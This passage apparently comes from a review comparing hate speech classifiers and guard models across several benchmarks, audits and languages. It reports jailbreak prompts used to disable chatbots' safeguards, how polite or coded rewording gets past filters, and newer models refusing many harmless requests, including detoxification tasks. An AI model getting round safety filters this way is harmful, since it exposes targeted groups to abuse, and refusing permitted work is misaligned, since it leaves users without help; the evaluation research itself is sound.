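The largest hand-labelled test is HateBench, which Shen and colleagues built from six models' statements about 34 groups. After removing refusals, they had 7,838 texts. Two of the researchers read each text, and a third joined when they disagreed. They judged 3,641 texts hateful and 4,197 harmless. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, the researchers' agreement was 0.85 overall, 0.96 for text from GPT-4 and 0.61 for text from OPT, an older Meta model.

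The researchers then ran eight classifiers on these texts: OpenAI's, Perspective (using its identity attack score, not its toxicity score) and six encoders that anyone can download. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Macro-F1 | Recall | Precision | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 81% | 89% | 8% |
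| OpenAI | 0.852 | 90% | 81% | 19% |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 85% | 79% | 19% |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 87% | 77% | 22% |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 90% | 72% | 31% |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 86% | 72% | 28% |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 81% | 70% | 30% |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 76% | 69% | 29% |

TweetHate and OpenAI's classifier have similar macro-F1 scores but would suit different products. TweetHate missed almost twice as much hate speech, while OpenAI's classifier flagged more than twice as many harmless texts.

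The false positive rates of 8% and 19% come from harmless texts that were unusually difficult to classify. All of them were about groups that people often attack, and many contained swearing. Rates that high would be far too high for a chatbot, but a classifier would flag far fewer ordinary texts, such as recipes or work emails.

The classifiers generally did worse on social media comments written by people. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.632 on these and TweetHate scored 0.742. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because human writing is more varied. But different people labelled these comments, using a different method, so the labelling may explain part of the gap.

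Results also varied by group. Perspective's F1 ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. It scored 0.804 on the human comments about gay people, so the group alone does not explain the lower score. The researchers tested which words mattered by taking 1,000 texts and replacing one word at a time with a placeholder. The most influential word for each of Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's classifier was "gay".

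### Why GPT-4's text was harder

The scores depended heavily on which model had written the text, as these macro-F1 figures show.

| Source of the text | OpenAI | TweetHate | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.905 | 0.840 | 0.878 |
| GPT-4 | 0.658 | 0.824 | 0.621 |
| Vicuna | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.885 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.899 | 0.917 | 0.855 |
| Dolly2 | 0.852 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| OPT | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.715 |

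The score of OpenAI's classifier fell from 0.905 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.658 on text from GPT-4. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to two features of GPT-4's texts. The texts had a wider vocabulary and less natural, less readable sentences, and they often contained profanity even when they were harmless. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. In one example, a GPT-4 text praised women's multitasking in foul language, and OpenAI's classifier flagged it as hateful.

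Perspective appears to have caught a larger share of GPT-4's hate speech than of GPT-3.5's. It classified 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts correctly but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Together with its macro-F1 scores, these figures imply that it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and about 98% of GPT-4's. Its macro-F1 score was lower for GPT-4 because it flagged more than half of the harmless texts. The researchers conclude that classifiers struggle to identify hate speech from newer models, but their figures suggest otherwise for Perspective.

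The models swore partly because the prompts meant to disable their safeguards also included an instruction to swear constantly. GPT-4 sometimes swore while declining to insult anyone. Ordinary users rarely ask for constant swearing, so the result is better evidence that profanity misleads classifiers than that hate speech gets harder to catch as models improve. TweetHate's score hardly changed between the two models, so not every classifier has this weakness.

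### The 2026 replication

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, using the same prompts and the same six models, and added GPT-5-nano, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Instruct. Each model produced 1,836 outputs, for a total of 16,524. They couldn't label so many by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini, which labelled 5,054 outputs as hateful, 5,899 as harmless and 5,571 as refusals.

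| Model | Hateful texts in HateBench | Hateful texts in the replication | Refusals in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 | 201 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 | 8 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 | 24 |
| Mistral-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 | 6 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 | 1,521 |
| gpt-oss-20b | not tested | 0 | 1,520 |

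In this test, GPT-4 wrote no hate speech because both prompts meant to disable its safeguards had stopped working. One of them still worked on GPT-3.5. The newer OpenAI models refused more than 80% of all requests, while Mistral-Instruct refused almost none. Half of the requests asked for something positive or neutral, so the OpenAI models refused many of those too.

Becker and colleagues ran the classifiers on the original HateBench texts, which people had labelled, and on their own new texts. Their published scores match F1 for the hateful texts alone, not macro-F1, so this table also gives the original results as F1 for the hateful texts.

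| Classifier | HateBench texts, original study | HateBench texts, replication | New texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.824 |
| OpenAI, older version | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.824 |
| OpenAI, current version | not tested | 0.838 | 0.891 |
| Perspective | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.835 |
| LFTW | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| HSBERT | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.795 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.785 | 0.802 | 0.809 |
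| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.722 | 0.725 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.724 | 0.811 | 0.814 |

On the original texts, six of the eight scores were within 0.02 of the first study's. The classifiers again did worse on comments written by people, and much worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's. The gap between the two models remained in OpenAI's current version, which scored 0.941 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.658 on GPT-4's.

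Becker and colleagues report that their replication couldn't match the original scores on texts from Baichuan2 and OPT, but they don't explain why. TweetHate's score on Baichuan2's texts, for example, was 0.917 in the original study and 0.755 in the replication. The change of measure probably doesn't explain a gap this large, because Baichuan2's hateful and harmless texts were fairly evenly balanced.

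It is unclear how disabling a language model's safeguards affects detection. Shen and colleagues found that classifiers did about as well, or slightly better, when safeguards were disabled. Becker and colleagues report that performance consistently dropped in this case, but they also describe results that suggest the opposite, including a very low score for BERT-HateXplain on text from models with safeguards enabled.

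F1 is a poor measure for comparing how well a classifier works on texts from models in their normal state and from models with disabled safeguards, because it depends on the share of texts that are hateful. In HateBench, that share was 14% for models in their normal state and 61% for those with disabled safeguards. A classifier that caught 87% of the hate speech and flagged 15% of the harmless texts in both sets would have an F1 of 0.63 for the normal state and 0.88 for disabled safeguards.

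Both studies found that deliberate rewording lowers detection sharply, so these scores apply only to text that nobody has tried to disguise.

### Can a language model replace the human labellers?

Becker and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini as a judge before relying on it. They gave it the UN definition of hate speech, some examples and a reminder that swearing isn't necessarily hateful. On the original HateBench texts, it agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless.

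They also labelled 900 of the new outputs by hand, 100 from each model. GPT-5-mini caught 92% of the texts that people labelled hateful, but people agreed with only 79% of its "hateful" labels. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 1,100 of GPT-5-mini's 5,054 "hateful" labels are wrong.

This may help explain why the replication counted more hateful texts from the same models. Both studies used the same versions of Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT, which are fixed, downloadable models, but their combined count rose by about half, from 2,241 in the original study to 3,346 in the replication. Some of the increase could come from differences in setup, since Dolly2's texts were also much longer the second time, but a stricter judge would also raise the count. GPT-5-mini disagreed with people most often about OPT, whose count rose the most. The original labellers had also found OPT's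 texts the hardest to agree on, so it isn't clear that every disagreement is the judge's mistake.

The accuracy of the judge, GPT-5-mini, also varied by group. On the original texts, its F1 was 0.959 for Christians but 0.754 for Asian people and 0.761 for Black people. When GPT-5-mini supplies the labels, a classifier's low score on texts about Asian people may therefore come from the classifier's errors or from errors in the labels.

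A more serious problem is that OpenAI made both the judge and one of the classifiers. OpenAI's current classifier scored slightly below TweetHate on the human-labelled texts, but well above every other classifier when an OpenAI model supplied the labels. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the shared vendor is a likely reason.

The paper's own figures strengthen the suspicion. In the hand-labelled sample, the F1 between GPT-5-mini's labels and the human labels was 0.846. F1 is the same whichever set of labels counts as the truth, so a classifier that agreed perfectly with people would have scored only about 0.85 against GPT-5-mini's labels. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.891, which suggests that it shares some mistakes with GPT-5-mini. The 0.838 figure is therefore more trustworthy for judging OpenAI's classifier.

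Becker and colleagues cite earlier research which found that language models can't simply replace human labellers but may still rank systems in the right order. Here, however, the shared vendor puts the ranking itself in doubt. A judge from another company, or several judges, would have made the test fairer.

### Thresholds and texts about gay people

The original study did not report its thresholds, so Becker and colleagues worked them out from the published data. They then tried many new thresholds for each classifier and kept the one with the highest F1. This makes the results somewhat optimistic, because calculating F1 requires the correct labels, which a deployer doesn't have for new answers.

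The choice of threshold mattered little for TweetHate, LFTW and Detoxify, whose F1 scores stayed nearly level over a wide range. It mattered more for Perspective and OpenAI's current classifier, and a great deal for HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain.

The original threshold for OpenAI's older classifier was much lower than the one that gave the best F1. Shen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.055 to pick hateful texts for a later experiment. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's own flag corresponds to a score of about 0.40. Someone who relied on that flag would probably have had fewer false positives than the first table shows but missed more hate speech.

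The new thresholds also led to many false positives for texts about gay people. Becker and colleagues report that Perspective correctly flagged 87 of these texts as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, a precision of 15%. One of the wrongly flagged texts said that gay people are awesome and that the writer was glad to be gay. All the other classifiers except BERT-HateXplain had the same problem.

These counts need some caution. They add up to 595 flagged texts, but the new dataset contains only 314 texts about gay people and the original only 222. Becker and colleagues don't say where the others came from. They also found that the problem disappeared when they went back to the original study's results. They concluded that their "optimal" thresholds had caused it. A threshold chosen for the best overall score can evidently work very badly for one group without this showing in the overall score.

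### The missing hate speech from newer models

Becker and colleagues write that classifiers still do significantly worse on newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5 than on older ones. Their data can't support this for GPT-5-nano, because that model wrote no hate speech. Its 315 texts were all harmless, so they can be used only to measure false positives. The texts from gpt-oss-20b and the new texts from GPT-4 have the same limitation.

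All the hateful texts in the replication came from GPT-3.5 and five downloadable models with about 7 billion parameters each. The newest of these, Mistral-Instruct, belongs to a model family that dates from 2023. Some of the small models also produced rambling or nonsensical text, unlike current chatbots.

Newer models still write hate speech occasionally, as OpenAI's count of hateful answers in ChatGPT shows. Those answers come from real conversations rather than requests to say something toxic about a group, and they may well be longer and subtler. A useful test of filters would use several hundred of these answers, labeled by people and mixed with harmless answers from the same conversations. OpenAI could run this test, but outside researchers generally couldn't.

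### Implicit hate speech

Newer models might also express hostility more politely. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested how well classifiers detect hate speech that sounds like a reasonable argument. It used language models to rewrite 4,745 hateful social media posts without slurs or threats.

The rewritten texts combine a widely shared value with a claim about the group, and leave the reader to draw the conclusion. A mild example would be, "A neighbourhood suffers when tenants pay late. Ruritanians have a habit of paying late." The implied conclusion is that landlords should turn Ruritanians away. One further version of each text replaced the group's name with a coded reference. Another presented the argument as a social media post with disclaimers and hints.

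The table shows the percentage of texts that some of the twelve systems flagged as hateful, and the percentage that human checkers accepted as implicit hate speech.

| System | Original posts | Polite argument | Coded group name | Disguised post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
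| ShieldGemma (2B) | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| HateRoBERTa, an encoder | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |
| Accepted by human checkers | not checked | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

The encoders did worst, which is consistent with their reacting mainly to hostile words. General language models did better but still missed many texts. GPT-5-mini, the judge in the replication, flagged only about half of the texts in the two hardest versions. The replication's labels may therefore miss some implicit hate speech, although GPT-5-mini had different instructions in the replication.

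The decline is less steep than it looks, because human checkers accepted only 64% of the disguised posts as implicit hate speech. A filter that agreed with them perfectly would have flagged only that 64%. By that standard, GPT-5-mini's 49.8% is respectable, but Llama Guard 3's 0.6% is still very poor.

The main results also leave out harmless texts, a limitation Su and colleagues acknowledge, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Gemma 3 may have scored high partly because it flags too much. Excessive flagging is a particular concern with implicit hate speech, because a filter strict enough to catch the argument about late rent might also block a serious discussion of migration or crime. The systems had the most trouble with hostility over politics and social class, where the texts most resembled ordinary debate.

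Su and colleagues also tested why the systems fail. They gave three small language models each text along with its unstated intermediate conclusion, which in the rent example might be "Ruritanians are bad for the neighbourhood". One of the models, Qwen3-4B, then flagged 92.4% of disguised posts, up from 23.0%. The researchers conclude that these models can recognise hostility but fail to work out the missing step. That is plausible, but the added sentence is openly hostile, so the models may have reacted to that sentence alone.

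These generated texts seem to resemble real implicit hate speech closely. When checkers saw 155 real examples from Twitter mixed with 155 generated ones, they told them apart 57% of the time, not much better than guessing.

### Guard models on chatbot answers

Most recent comparisons of guard models use chatbot answers, the text an output filter has to check, but they pool hate speech with violence, crime, self-harm and other risks. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) collected F1 scores (out of 100) for many guard models on six sets containing 12,347 answers in total. The table includes three of these sets.

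| Guard model | SafeRLHF | XSTest | WildGuardTest | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8B) | 81.7 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 70.5 | 92.1 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral (3B) | 62.0 | 93.5 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 63.8 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 (4B) | 63.2 | 86.9 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 42.5 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
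| ShieldGemma (27B) | 52.6 | 83.0 | 52.4 | 65.6 |

The top five models' average scores are within four points of one another, but a single model's score can differ by 30 points between test sets. A deployer would learn more from testing filters on a few hundred of its own product's answers than from this ranking.

HaloGuard's top ranking is also doubtful. Its developers chose its thresholds on the same six test sets used to rank it. When they chose the thresholds on one half of the data and tested on the other, its average score fell to 83.3, just below Qwen3Guard's. They had also studied the model's errors on these sets to decide what further training examples to write. Even with these advantages, HaloGuard missed 30% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest.

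Some apparent errors are mistakes in the tests. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors made by an earlier version of their model and judged that 19% were due to wrong labels in the test sets and 18% to a difference in policy, with some overlap. A vendor has an interest in explaining away its model's errors, but a perfect score on these test sets is probably neither possible nor desirable.

They also found that a guard model can score fairly well even if its classifications depend mostly on the request rather than the answer. They tested this with pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. The first version of HaloGuard averaged 72.8 on the six sets but classified both answers correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. In its training data, nearly every unsafe answer was harmful from the first word, and the request was usually enough to predict the label. A hate speech filter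 with this fault would block a chatbot's reply condemning a slur because the user had asked about the slur. It could also miss the landlord's notice about Ruritanians, since that request was harmless. The developers reduced the problem by training on 106,043 further answers, half of them safe and half unsafe, written to give contrasting replies to the same requests.

Qwen3Guard's scores can also depend on whether testers count its middle label, "controversial", as safe or unsafe. In *RealGuard*, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 70.9 on SafeRLHF when "controversial" counted as unsafe and 63.4 when it counted as safe. For some of its averages, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses whichever setting did better on each test set, an advantage deployers don't have because they must pick one setting. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) averaged the two settings.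 In their wider comparison, which also included users' requests and other languages, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard tied at 84.9.

Written reasoning doesn't clearly help with this task. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a small guard model that gives only a verdict with two that reason first. On answers to requests with text or images, the verdict-only model averaged 77.3, only slightly higher than the other two, which averaged 76.6 and 77.1.

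None of these averages covers hate speech separately, and a high average doesn't guarantee that a filter will catch it. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard also averages 83.6 on the six sets of answers, yet it flagged only 57.9% of the original hateful posts in the test by Su and colleagues. A small version of ShieldGemma flagged 82.2% of them, although ShieldGemma's largest version is at the bottom of the table.

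## Which groups and languages bear the errors?

Filters tend to block harmless text about gay people, Black people, Muslims and Jews more often than other harmless text. They often miss hate speech aimed at disabled people, and some recent language models miss more hate speech when it targets women. There is far less evidence for languages other than English, and some of it concerns chatbots' answers rather than filters.

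### How a group's name becomes a sign of hate

Classifiers learn from collections of text in which some groups' names appear mainly in abuse. In HateXplain, a collection of social media posts, labellers marked as hate speech 85% of the sentences that name marginalised groups in neutral words, such as "gay" or "Muslim" (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, *Lost in Moderation*, 2025).

Suppose a training set has the same imbalance for Ruritanians, so that 85% of the sentences naming them are hateful, compared with 50% of all sentences. A very simple classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence, would add ln(0.85 / 0.15), or 1.73, to the logit whenever "Ruritanians" appears. The other words in "Two Ruritanians complained about the noise" might give a logit of −1 and a score of 0.27. Adding "Ruritanians" would raise the logit to 0.73 and the score to 0.67, so a filter with a threshold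 of 0.5 would flag this harmless sentence.

The group's name affects the score of an openly hateful sentence much less. If the logit is 3, adding 1.73 raises the score only from 0.95 to 0.99. Hartmann and colleagues found that changing the group's name generally affected commercial filters' scores for harmless sentences more than their scores for hateful ones.

Larger classifiers can take the rest of the sentence into account, but training does little to teach them this if the group's name alone usually predicts the label. OpenAI's early classifier, which flagged the phrase "all immigrants" by itself, had probably learned such a shortcut. The shortcut also causes false negatives, because a classifier that relies on names can miss hostility towards a group that the text refers to in some other way.

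In 2018 Dixon and colleagues showed that toxicity classifiers often flagged harmless statements such as "I'm gay". OpenAI's first filter had similar trouble with words for groups of people. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that it marked a positive text containing the word "lesbian" as unsafe. Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that classifiers too often flagged African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. In 2021 Xu and colleagues found that methods for making language models less toxic also worked badly for that dialect.

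### Dialect, reclaimed slurs and quotation

Some harmless texts look hateful unless the reader knows who is speaking and why. For example, labellers who don't know a dialect may mistake friendly teasing for abuse, and a classifier trained on their labels learns to associate the dialect's ordinary words with abuse.

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the insulted group now use among themselves with pride or affection. It is still an insult when an outsider uses it with contempt. Quotation and counter-speech are also difficult for filters because they often repeat the hateful words. For example, "It is wrong to call Ruritanians dishonest" contains nearly every word of the insult "Ruritanians are dishonest."

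Reclaimed slurs are even harder to judge in a chatbot's output, because a language model doesn't belong to any group. If a user asks a chatbot to polish a poem containing a reclaimed slur, the judgment depends on who the user is, but the output filter usually receives only the poem.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five people from the targeted community had judged each post, and about 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed uses. Agreement between the systems and the community's majority verdict ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means chance. It was lowest for the slur that Black people have reclaimed, on which nearly every system did worse than chance. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use.

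The test put the filters at a disadvantage, because the people judging the posts had to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a filter can't normally know. WildGuard is also meant for conversations with chatbots, not for separate posts. The results for OpenAI's classifier are hard to interpret, because Chance and Chang say it writes explanations, but OpenAI's service returns only scores and flags. Its scores are more informative. Many posts that the community considered reclaimed uses had high scores for hate or harassment, while many contemptuous uses of a slur against women had hate scores near zero.

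### HateCheck and the identity-swap study

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether a classifier's mistakes come from dialect, quotation or a group's name. Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck in 2021 to separate such causes. It divides 3,728 short English texts into 29 tests that each check one ability, such as recognising a threat, a misspelled insult or a quotation that the writer condemns.

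Many of the texts come in pairs. A mild pair in the same style would be "Ruritanians are dishonest" and "Ruritanians are not dishonest". A classifier that reacts only to the name, or only to "dishonest", gives both sentences the same label and gets one wrong. In other pairs, both texts should get the same label, for example when one is a misspelled version of the other.

HateCheck also repeats many of its sentences for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used 421 sentences that exist in all seven versions, of which 325 are hateful. They then calculated, for each group,

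excess miss rate = the group's miss rate − the average miss rate of the other six groups

The wording is identical apart from the group, so a difference in the miss rate must come from the group's name.

Four recent general language models from Chinese companies were tested on classifying each text. Vendors don't sell these models as filters, but a deployer could use them that way. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful texts and on harmless ones, was between 95% and 97%, but three of them missed more hate speech against women.

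| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess miss rate for women, in percentage points | The same, with a definition of hate speech in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only two hateful sentences about women. Hy4 missed 30 of 325 (9.2%), compared with an average of about three sentences (0.9%) per group for the other groups.

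Wang and Song also asked the models to explain their verdicts. In 22 of Hy4's 30 misses, the model described the sentence about women as personal dislike or as aimed at one person, but described the same sentence about another group as an attack on that group. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, such as a remark about "women like you", which may be meant for one woman. But "immigrants like you" is equally ambiguous, and the models treated such phrases differently. Their explanations may not show how they reached their verdicts, so the difference in miss rates is stronger evidence than the stated reasons.

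Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, slightly reduced the gap for women, but the change could be due to chance. The definition leaves out immigrants, and adding it clearly raised Hy4's excess miss rate for them, from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. In some cases, the model's output included the explanation that immigrants were not on the list. A policy-reading classifier given OpenAI's closed list of eight characteristics might well do the same.

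GLM's false positives, by contrast, included 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, most of that gap disappeared. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives for Black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. An uneven test set can therefore make a classifier look biased against a group's name when it actually misclassifies reclaimed slurs. These errors are still a problem for the people who use those words, but a developer would have to fix them differently.

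The newer models seem better at recognising counter-speech. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 (16%) of the 173 texts that quote hate speech to condemn it. The small Llama-3 model that Melis and colleagues tested got 94% of such sentences wrong.

### Audits of commercial filters

Hartmann and colleagues ran the largest audit of commercial filters, sending five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. The audit covered eight groups and used four collections of text, each half hateful and half harmless. The table shows two of the collections. HateXplain consists of short posts, many openly abusive, while ToxiGen contains machine-written statements that mostly avoid slurs.

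| Service | HateXplain: harmless texts flagged | HateXplain: hate speech missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| Google's cloud service | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |

Every service flagged a lot of harmless text in HateXplain, where rude words and names of groups are common. On ToxiGen, most services flagged harmless text less often but missed far more hate speech. ToxiGen is closer to what an output filter has to check, because a language model wrote most of it.

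Some groups fared much worse than these averages. The ToxiGen sample contained 400 texts about Jews, half of them harmless. Google's service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Most of the services also missed a lot of hate speech against disabled people.

Hartmann and colleagues tested how much the names of groups mattered by making about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the group, such as one about gay people and one about straight people. Words for LGBT people raised the scores in every service. "Gay" had the largest effect, averaging 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people usually did not raise them, and often gave slightly lower scores than "white". OpenAI's classifier showed the smallest differences overall.

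The researchers also read a sample of the errors. In the sample from OpenAI's classifier, 15% of the false positives were neutral sentences that named a group, 12% were factual descriptions, 10% were reclaimed slurs, 7% involved dialect and 6% were counter-speech. The researchers judged another 10% to be hateful and therefore mislabelled in the test data. Of the hate speech that the classifier missed, 19% was implicit and 12% referred to the group indirectly.

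The audit predates OpenAI's current classifier, introduced in September 2024, so the percentages may no longer hold. The type of error probably persists to some extent. Becker and colleagues tested the current version and still found many false positives for texts about gay people, although their choice of thresholds caused much of the problem.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, concentrated on false positives. For services that return a simple flag, they calculated

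speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts

A value of 2 means the filter wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as average. The study tested five services on 543,859 comments and posts, and on 23,722 texts meant to resemble what people ask language models to write. Most texts in the second set were plot summaries of films and television episodes, which counted as harmless if the film or episode had a rating suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds.

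In the comments, OpenAI's classifier had its worst value, 2.19, for texts about religions other than Christianity. It wrongly flagged roughly 44% of harmless comments about those religions, compared with about 20% of all harmless comments. In the plot summaries and similar texts, its worst value was 5.05, for texts about men. That result probably has little to do with hate speech. The researchers read 50 of the classifier's false positives from this group of texts and found that 29 involved violence and only one involved hatred aimed at a group. Stories about men may contain more fights, which would help explain the high value.

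The filters also tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about gay or straight people as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. A deployer who checks only the hate category could therefore conclude that a filter treats disabled people fairly, even if it blocks harmless stories about them as self-harm.

*Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) found the same sensitivity to violence in television scripts. OpenAI's classifier flagged 69% of 81 real scripts from popular American series, 19% of the scripts that GPT-3.5 wrote from episode summaries, and 17% of those by GPT-4. Scores for hate were very low. The researchers also compared episodes about different groups, but had too few episodes to draw conclusions. The audit is good evidence that a filter covering many categories can block ordinary entertainment, but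 almost none about hate speech.

Filters for live chat can be much worse. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent over 107,000 messages to AutoMod, which checks viewers' comments on the streaming site Twitch. AutoMod checks chat messages rather than a chatbot's answers, and has to do so almost instantly. At its strictest setting, it caught 22% of the hateful messages. On two collections of implicit hate speech, it caught 6.8%. When the researchers added slurs to messages that AutoMod had missed, it blocked all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people. These results are roughly what one would expect from a word list, although Twitch says that AutoMod uses machine learning.

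### When the model refuses before the filter acts

Refusal training, which leads the model itself to decline requests without a separate filter, can create similar inequalities. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detoxification*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine language models to rewrite hateful or offensive posts politely while keeping their meaning. A forum moderator might make the same request to remove the abuse from a post but keep the complaint.

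Depending on the model and the collection of posts, the models refused between 3% and 32% of the English requests. These figures include answers that did the job but added a lecture. To see which posts the models refused most, the researchers calculated

bias ratio = the category's share of the refused posts / the category's share of all posts

The ratio was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, so the models refused posts on these subjects more often than others. It was only 0.81 for gender and sex. However, the wording of the posts differed between categories, and the models refused the more toxic posts more often. Some of the difference between categories may therefore come from how toxic the posts were.

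Hate about gender led to fewer refusals here, and Wang and Song found that it led to more misses. Both results would make sense if the models associate women less strongly with hate speech than they do other groups. Words for women are common in ordinary writing, so they may be a weaker sign of hate than words for a small religious minority. But the studies used different models and tasks, and neither tested this explanation.

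### Languages other than English

Filters work less well in languages with fewer labelled examples. Developers also need people who know the local insults, because a translated English test won't contain them. IBM's word-list method, for example, can mislabel sentences whose regional slurs are missing from the list.

OpenAI says its classifier has improved across forty languages, but it may still be much worse in Bengali than in English. The company's developer document gives accuracy figures by category, not by language, so a deployer with Bengali-speaking customers can't use them to estimate how much hate speech the filter will miss.

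PolyGuard, a family of guard models for 17 languages, has a similar gap in its documentation. The models judge whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Mozilla.ai's page *PolyGuard* reports F1 scores from 0.76 to 0.97 on four test sets, but doesn't break them down by language. On the page's figures, PolyGuard wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless texts in one set and 73% in another. Because results vary so much between test sets, a good overall score is weak evidence of good performance in any one of the 17 languages.

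HateCheck-style tests would be more helpful because they show which abilities a filter lacks in each language. SEA-HateCheck applies the method to Southeast Asian languages. A deployer could also have native speakers write a few dozen pairs of sentences, including local slurs and remarks that condemn them.

Chatbots' own answers can vary with the language too. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared answers in English and Persian from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The ADL collected 800 answers to eight prompts in March 2026, during the war with Iran, as The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026) reports. All four chatbots did better in English at rejecting antisemitic conspiracy theories. In Persian they often avoided the question or partly accepted its premise. One prompt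 contained a derogatory Persian term that compares a country's behaviour to that of Jews, and the Persian answers mostly treated the prompt as an ordinary question about international relations.

The ADL tested answers rather than filters, and a filter might not have changed much, because an evasive answer usually isn't hate speech and even a perfect filter would let it through. The ADL also decided what counted as a good answer to questions about an ongoing war, and the newspaper gives no error rates. Still, the Persian slur shows how a system can miss hostility in one language that it would probably recognise in another.

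Im and colleagues also repeated their test in French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean, and the models refused less often in most of these languages than in English. This could mean that the models were better at recognizing the request's harmless purpose in those languages, or that their refusal training was weaker there. The test contained no harmful requests, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. In four of the five languages, posts about political ideology were the most affected.

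### Remedies and their side effects

The most common remedy is to balance the training data so that a group's name appears in harmless sentences as often as in hateful ones. OpenAI did this with its artificial template sentences. Proebsting and colleagues tested OpenAI's classifier on similar templates and found almost no false positives for six of the nine groups. But texts naming LGBT people had 3.59 times the average false positive rate, and those naming straight people had 1.83 times the average.

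Even where the templates seemed to work, the improvement didn't fully carry over to real comments. For religions other than Christianity, the classifier's speech suppression was 0.1 on the templates but 2.19 on the comments. Comments on religion are often long, argumentative and political, unlike the templates. Proebsting and colleagues had no version of the classifier trained without templates, so they couldn't measure how much the templates had helped.

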